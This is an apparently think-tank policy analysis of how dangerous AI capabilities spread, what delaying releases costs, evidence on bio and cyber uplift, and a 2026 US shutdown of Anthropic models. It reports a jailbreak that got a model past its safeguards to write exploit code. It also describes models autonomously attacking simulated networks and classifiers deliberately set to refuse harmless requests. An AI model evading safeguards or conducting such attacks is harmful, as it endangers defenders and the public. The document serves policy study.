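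Training cost has never been a barrier for some specialised tools. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. At the rate used earlier, $225 million for 10²⁶ operations, training it would cost about $225. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar design tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

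### Being first and catching up

The cost of reaching a capability first is a poor guide to the cost of reaching it later. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Pilz and colleagues describe this with two functions. Chips turn dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

performance = *a*(*h*(dollars))

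Here *h* is the number of operations that a given sum buys, and *a* is the performance that a given number of operations produces. Both improve over time. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this improvement, adapted from work on training data by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget produces a better model, so those who spend most stay ahead.

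Suppose training a model with a certain ability costs $3 billion today, and the cost falls to a third each year. A company that spends $1 billion on a run will have the ability in one year. A company with $100 million will have it in about three years, and a group with $1 million in about seven. After three years, the company spending $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $27 billion at the start, so the leaders keep finding new abilities while the old ones spread.

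An attacker benefits from the access effect even if the leading developers pull further ahead. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs a model good enough to breach that network, and a better model elsewhere doesn't stop him unless somebody uses it to protect the hospital.

### What a $20 billion capability costs later

At the same rate, a capability that costs $20 billion today would cost about $2.2 billion in two years and $0.74 billion in three. Twenty billion is probably far more than any final training run has cost so far, but the cost would fall by the same proportion from any starting price.

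The threefold rate is an assumption. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), another CNAS paper, used Epoch AI's estimates that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 13) and that chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years (1.6 to 2.9). At these rates, the cost of reaching a given performance falls by a factor of about 3.7 a year.

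| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 3-fold | $2.2 billion | $0.74 billion |
| Central estimates | 3.7-fold | $1.4 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Central estimate for algorithms, no better chips | 2.7-fold | $2.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Slow end of both ranges | 2.4-fold | $3.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Fast end of both ranges | 7.4-fold | $0.36 billion | $0.05 billion |

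The last two rows exaggerate the uncertainty a little, because both estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by so much, but the range is wide even without them. The estimates predate reasoning models, which improved efficiency far more than most other innovations, so costs may now fall faster. However, the table understates a follower's total spending because it covers only computing for the final run, not staff and experiments.

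Two pairs of models in Epoch AI's data give a rough check on the central estimate of algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, scored higher than GPT-4 had 21 months earlier and used about a sixth as many operations, almost exactly the saving the estimate predicts. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, came within two points of GPT-5's score with about an eleventh of the operations. It appeared less than six months after GPT-5, but a saving that large would have taken about 29 months if algorithms had improved only at the estimated rate. Its final run would have cost about $13 million at the price per operation used earlier.

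Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and two pairs are too few to establish a trend. Still, the difference between six months and 29 months suggests that followers now have help beyond general algorithmic progress.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An attacker doesn't need to train a model if someone else publishes a good enough one. High training costs therefore keep a capability in few hands only until one company that can afford the training releases the weights for free download. After that, the company can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can usually undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

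The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is therefore the best available measure of how long the barrier lasts. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI used a statistical test to decide whether a closed model was "clearly better", and uncertain cases counted in the open-weight model's favor. If the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months.

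The lag also varies with the skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested hacking skills. The best open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack through a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

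In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the network attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which makes it capable of attacking a small, poorly defended company by itself once somebody has given it access to the network. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately included a route for the attack.

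The gap was wider on 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models reached it for an average of 20 flaws.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October the leading open-weight model on cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the frontier. These results show no clear trend. AISI found that the lag was shrinking, while Epoch AI found that it was growing slightly on general ability, and Epoch AI's latest cyber figure is towards the top of AISI's range. The measured lag can depend as much on the choice of test as on the model. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a broad set of tests, whereas AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks.

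### How distillation helps followers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own, cheaper model to produce similar answers. The developer still needs a competent base model, but it avoids much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer paid for.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can stay close to them. Distillation is the most convincing explanation because it mainly helps whoever is behind. Inventing better algorithms doesn't explain it well, because the leaders can afford more experiments and higher salaries. Copying published or leaked ideas helps, but the leaders can copy too, and a follower that learns a method on the day of a release may still need three months to train a model with it.

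Distilling a model doesn't take much data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with about four billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude.

It is uncertain how much computing distillation saves. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the saving was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. This gap suggests that single tests are a poor guide. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size across several tests with a sixth of the training data, but other improvements contributed. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving across a broad range of skills, probably less than tenfold.

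A fourfold saving would explain much of Kimi K2.5's result. It would reduce the 29 months of algorithmic progress to about 13, which is still more than twice the actual lag. Copied ideas, faster progress since reasoning models appeared, and training aimed at the tests could explain the rest.

Distillation can't transfer everything to a much smaller model. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, while a distilled version with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Reasoning skills usually also require large-scale reinforcement learning, which the follower has to pay for. Sequoia Capital, an investor, argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong base model and a nearly leading one, but doesn't fully explain the success of Chinese developers, who also have excellent researchers and substantial computing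 power.

A follower can only distil a model that it can use, so restricting a closed model may delay imitators as well as misuse. The developer could achieve some of the delay to imitators by detecting and blocking bulk collection of the model's outputs instead. Refusals may also slow imitators. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so weak at exploits, since a follower has few examples to copy if American models refuse to write them. That is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have given hacking a low priority.

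### What CNAS expected in 2024

In a March 2024 paper, Scharre projected that rising costs would leave only a handful of companies at the frontier while older capabilities spread rapidly, and both have happened.

He also projected that a model as good as GPT-4, which he priced at $50 million in 2022, would cost $4 million to train in 2024 and $250,000 by 2026. His 2024 projection was close, since DeepSeek-V3, a better model, would have cost about $7 million at the end of that year at the rate used above.

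He expected developers without access to new chips to reach leading capabilities two to three years after the leaders. This underestimated their progress and was therefore too optimistic about American security. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

This doesn't quite refute Scharre, because he assumed that export controls would work perfectly and deny China any chip newer than 2020. But Chinese companies had already bought about 100,000 of the newer chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first controls, and some were smuggling chips or renting them abroad. His projection also left out distillation.

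The lag could still grow. American companies are building data centres that Chinese companies can't match while the controls last, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

### Is the barrier stronger than the lag suggests?

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag may be too low. These models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by nearly a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from outside companies hosting the models poorly during private tests, which can lower scores.

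Developers also hold back some of their best models, which shortens the measured lag without helping anyone catch up. A lag measured from the release date leaves out, for example, the four months Anthropic held back its Mythos models.

The usual measurements are also backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current ability. The second number matters more to a government deciding whether to restrict a new model, but nobody can measure it in advance. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen since it began testing, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will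 make similar jumps. Three months later, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models.

However, the lag understates the danger of open-weight models in one respect. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the Kimi K3 test, but a criminal using the public versions has to get past those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal may therefore find a weaker model that always complies more useful than a stronger one that usually refuses.

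Even when a strong model's weights are free, running it is still expensive for large campaigns, though not for single attacks. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If an attempt with Kimi K3 cost as much as one with GLM-5.2 and one in ten succeeded, each success would cost about $460. Successfully attacking 10,000 similar networks would then cost $4.6 million, which would stop most individuals but not a state. The price will also fall, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less.

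The cost of running a model matters even less in biology. A novice who wants advice on growing a pathogen needs some long conversations with one model, not thousands of copies working at once. The novice's main expenses would be the laboratory and materials.

### What defenders can do with a few months

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in August. Restricting the closed model can keep the ability from attackers for at most seven months, or less if someone steals the weights. From August, the restriction prevents very little misuse, because attackers can download the open-weight model, but the developer still loses sales because of it. A pause agreed among the leading companies would have the same problem as more developers became able to train such a model.

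Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people the "critical period". This period is useful only if somebody notices the capability at the start. Developers may miss it in testing, and the public, including attackers, may then find it first.

In cybersecurity, a head start can help defenders a lot. The partners with early access to Mythos could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. But a repair protects people only once it reaches their machines, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from repairs that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Delivering updates faster could therefore make a short head start much more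 useful.

Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. If he is right, a few months may be enough for a large software company to repair its products, but not for the hospitals that use them to adapt.

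Defenders in biology have fewer ways to use the time. A stronger model may not find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped design. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and checking orders for synthetic DNA, so that an attacker who has the knowledge still can't get the materials. These controls would still work after the model had spread, but a government that started writing them only when a dangerous model appeared would probably need more than seven months.

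## How much harm must a delay prevent to be worth its cost?

A delay is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, weighted by probability, exceeds its total cost. A 30-day delay costing $3.3 billion would have to lower the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by about a third of a percentage point. Nobody has measured how much a delay lowers that chance. Based on forecasts for biological attacks, a one-month delay would come close to breaking even, but only if the model would give attackers far more help than the one large laboratory trial has found. The case for delay is stronger when somebody uses the time to repair safeguards or software.

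### The break-even test

A delay passes the test if:

fall in probability of a catastrophe × damage > full cost of the delay

In the earlier example of a model with a 26-week payback window, the delay costs the developer $3.3 billion. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the delay must lower its probability by at least 0.33 percentage points to be worth that cost. US agencies typically value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). At that value, $1 trillion is equivalent to 100,000 deaths, and the delay must save at least 330 lives on average.

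The required fall changes a great deal with both figures:

| Cost of a 30-day delay | Damage of $100 billion | Damage of $1 trillion | Damage of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.14 billion (every developer waits) | 0.14 points | 0.014 points | 0.0014 points |
| $1.6 billion (52-week window) | 1.6 points | 0.16 points | 0.016 points |
| $3.3 billion (26-week window) | 3.3 points | 0.33 points | 0.033 points |
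| $12.2 billion (7-week window) | 12.2 points | 1.2 points | 0.12 points |

A delay can't remove more risk than the model would have added. If releasing a model would raise the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points in total, a delay can prevent at most $1 billion in expected harm, so one costing $3.3 billion isn't worth it, however well the government uses the time.

### What the developer's loss leaves out

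The $3.3 billion is a private cost to the developer. The cost to society could be lower, because some of the developer's lost sales go to rivals, or higher, because users lose something too.

Suppose a customer would pay $100 for a month of the new model, which is worth $150 to them and costs $40 to run. During the delay, they buy a rival's model at the same price. It also costs $40 to run but is worth only $130 to them. The developer loses $60 of margin and the rival gains $60, so society loses only the $20 by which the customer is worse off. If the customer buys nothing during the delay, society loses $110, which is the developer's $60 margin plus the $50 of value the customer would have received above the price.

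With these invented numbers, a delay that costs the developer $3.3 billion costs society $1.1 billion if every customer switches to a rival and about $6 billion if every customer goes without. The first case is more realistic while several companies sell similar models. A government may still object if the rival is foreign, because its own country loses the profit margin even though the world as a whole does not.

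No one seems to have published an estimate of what users would lose in a month without a new frontier model. The loss could be large if the model would speed up medical research. Users also lose something when a model is restricted after release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity and slow or stop tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

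Delayed defensive uses are harder to count. If criminals already have a fairly good model, keeping a better one from defenders for a month could raise the chance of a successful attack, and the delay would then fail the test at any price. A government can avoid much of this cost by letting defenders in early, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026)

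### Harm that is only postponed

An attacker who needs the new model may wait for it. Suppose a trillion-dollar attack has a 0.33% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $3.3 billion. If the delay moves the attack back by 30 days without making it less likely, the postponement is worth about $8 million at a discount rate of 3% a year.

A delay does more good if the danger builds up over time. Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points a month to the chance of a catastrophe until an open-weight model with the same ability appears seven months later. Releasing the closed model immediately adds 0.7 points, and releasing it a month late adds 0.6. The delay removes only 0.1 points, which is too little to justify spending $3.3 billion on it if a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. But if the developer uses the month to halve the risk from its model, the remaining six months add only 0.3 points,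 so the delay removes 0.4 points and is worth its cost.

A government that asks for a delay should therefore be able to say what will be different at the end of it.

### What the laboratory trial found

The best evidence on whether models help novices with dangerous laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their safety classifiers switched off.

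The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use language models. They worked with a harmless research virus and attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

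Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, although this difference could also be due to chance (P = 0.059). People with models also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

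The trial leaves open the possibility that models help an attacker. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group completed them that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have hindered participants slightly or helped them considerably, but probably didn't triple their chances of success.

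Tests done on a computer have had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found that AI agents matched or outperformed biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical procedures, but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity.

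One explanation for the gap is that novices need practical skill to act on good advice. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't spot, particularly with DNA sequences, and 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, so better models and better-trained users could narrow the gap. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, so the evidence on practical skill is more than a year behind the models that governments now have to judge.

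The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of an attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that contained the right materials, and they didn't have to hide what they were doing.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's hacking tests show much larger abilities, and in them the model carries out the work itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack on a simulated company network described in the previous section. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

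A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the attack in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in three of ten attempts. A government relying on the April figures would have been using an outdated result by May, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

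The six successes in ten were against simulated networks with no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that an attacker would succeed 60% of the time. AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks, which a catastrophic attack on a power grid or a hospital system might have to breach.

### What developers' own labels mean

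OpenAI classifies models by the harm they could do. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that a suitably equipped Astra can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model that OpenAI labelled "Critical".

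Two days later OpenAI released it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. The "Critical" label describes what a model can do without its safeguards, but the risk to the public also depends on how well those safeguards work and who gets around them. A government that automatically delayed every "Critical" model would ignore both of these factors.

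Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while one at CB-2 could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic made the same judgment about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

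Outsiders have little to check this against. In its review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work, and says the newest automated CB-2 test it knows of dates from May. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in staying below the threshold, though its admission that the question is close counts somewhat in its favour.

### From ability to probability

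These results don't give the probability of a catastrophe, because a trial measures whether people who attempt a task can do it. The chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, how many of them would try, whether the police would catch them, and whether the attack would work.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk from one kind of attack, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He estimates the number of people at each level of education, the share who could make the virus, the share who would be stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. He puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at about 20%, and the deaths from such an epidemic at about 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

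Righetti then asks what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That amounts to about 12,000 extra deaths a year on average, which he values at about $100 billion.

If a delay removed 30 days of that extra risk, it would prevent about $8 billion of expected harm, well above $3.3 billion. Six experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the estimate and were less pessimistic. Their median figures imply about 6,000 extra deaths a year, so removing 30 days of risk would be worth about $4 billion. Both figures assume that the model has reached the dangerous level. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it has, the benefit falls to between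 $0.4 billion and $0.8 billion. Delaying one developer would then not be worth its cost, though delaying every developer could still be if users' losses are small.

For a Forecasting Research Institute survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the laboratory trial's results, it was 0.2%. If a future trial found that models raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, the median forecast would be 0.7%.

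If the extra risk is 0.4 percentage points a year, a 30-day delay removes about 0.03 points. If the damage would be $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $0.3 billion, a tenth of what the delay costs. At $10 trillion, it is worth $3.3 billion, which equals the cost of the delay. Righetti's result looks much more favourable to delay mainly because he expects an epidemic to kill millions, whereas $1 trillion is the minimum damage in the survey's definition.

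The medians also don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first round of the survey, a quarter of them gave a probability of 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. There seems to be no comparable forecast for a catastrophic cyberattack, although models' cyber abilities are the best documented.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, through misuse or by acting on its own. Extinction is far worse than any harm in the table above, but his method for valuing a small probability also applies to smaller disasters.

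In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the best level of spending:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of the person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones illustrates this with an *η* of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a *V* of 180, which comes from dividing $10 million by average American consumption of about $56,000. With these values, the person should spend 1.8% of their income on reducing the risk.

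In his full calculation, Jones makes more generous assumptions about what money can achieve. He assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that half of it is avoidable, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, even if people care nothing about future generations. Jones doesn't know the true values, so he ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

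Spending nothing to reduce a risk is right when the risk is very small or when spending does little to lower it. Jones's model recommends spending nothing if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if each dollar is only a fifth as effective as he assumes. He chose the effectiveness figures himself because nobody has measured them, and they matter as much as the risk. Likewise, a high risk doesn't justify a delay that does nothing to lower it.

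If Jones is even roughly right, a delay costs much less than the danger would justify spending. One percent of American output is about $290 billion a year, enough to pay for nearly 90 delays at $3.3 billion each. However, this comparison is useful only to someone who thinks the delayed model contributes to extinction risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether society should develop transformative AI at all. In their main scenario, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, and they would accept an immediate one-off risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28%. Their limit is low despite the enormous assumed benefits because extinction would also end all later consumption.

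### Acting on a probability nobody has measured

The main objection to all these calculations is that they can justify almost anything. Someone who wants a delay can multiply an invented probability by a very large number of deaths and outweigh the developer's real lost sales. The laboratory trial partly supports this objection. The forecasters' median prediction was that 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks, and the virologists' was 40%, but only 5.2% did. If experts overestimate how much models help novices, policies based on their fears will be too strict.

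But experts have also erred in the other direction. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI not to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. A model did so within months of the survey. The median expert had said this would raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Yet forecasters in the later survey, which took place after a model had matched the team, put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. The two groups were different, but the contrast suggests that experts took the result more seriously as a hypothetical than the later forecasters did once it had happened.

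A government that allows an immediate release without estimating the probability is still, in effect, guessing that a delay would prevent too little harm to justify its cost. That guess may well be correct.

Egan and colleagues accept part of both arguments. They say the United States should not adopt policies "built solely on speculative fears", but that waiting for full evidence would leave people exposed because safeguards take time to develop. Their argument supports preparing early more clearly than it supports holding back any particular model, since a government can train inspectors and write emergency plans without reducing developers' sales.

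Testing is often a better response to uncertainty than a long delay. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, meaning that its release would raise the probability of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by two percentage points, and is otherwise harmless. Releasing it immediately causes $2 billion of expected harm. A 30-day delay costs $3.3 billion, so it isn't worthwhile even if it lets the developer remove the whole danger. If a one-week test would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the week costs about $0.8 billion, and the one-in-ten chance of then needing the 30-day delay adds $0.3 billion on average. The total of $1.1 billion is less than the $2 billion of expected harm it prevents.

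A developer could plausibly test a model's hacking ability in one week, because the model can attempt a simulated attack many times without a human participant. Biological tests take longer. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory and published their results nearly six months later. A 30-day delay is too short to repeat their trial, so a developer that wants such evidence before release would have to begin the trial with an unfinished version of the model and accept that the final one may be more capable.

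## What happened when the US government restricted finished models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two finished models three days after their release, and lifted the restrictions 18 days later. At the government's request, OpenAI gave its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted customers about two weeks before releasing it to the public. The order to Anthropic probably cost the company well under a billion dollars in sales. There is little public evidence that it made anyone safer, although officials had better reasons to worry than some critics admitted. Many of those critics accepted that a government might restrict a model, but objected to doing so by a private letter that gave no reasons.

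### A voluntary framework

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and help officials choose trusted partners to receive early access.

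The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. The public could wait much longer than a month, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence. The department relied on an older law, so this did not strictly contradict the order. But the voluntary framework wasn't due until 1 August, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow in June.

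### From a phone call to a shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these to refuse many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would usually gain nothing dangerous. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials hadn't objected.

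Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

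At 1 p.m. on 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to a source at the company. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m.

Anthropic and the White House disagree about how much warning the company had. Anthropic's source says officials gave no details of the threat. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours". Both accounts could be true, since officials may have asked for hours without explaining why.

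The jailbreak was probably not the only cause. The administration had earlier approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. An Anthropic source says Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. But Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports that suspected Chinese access was part of the reason for the limits.

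Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, denied that the dispute was related to the order.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that could also have military uses. Normally it publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. Lawfare explains that it can avoid that delay by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*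 calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The restriction also covered foreigners living in the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before a French engineer in San Francisco could use Fable 5, even if she worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and faced criminal and civil penalties for mistakes, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 but kept selling its other models.

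The general shutdown seems to have been intended. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)). If so, the rule about foreigners was the quickest legal tool available. That would explain why it addressed the danger so poorly. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, but the letter did not restrict American users.

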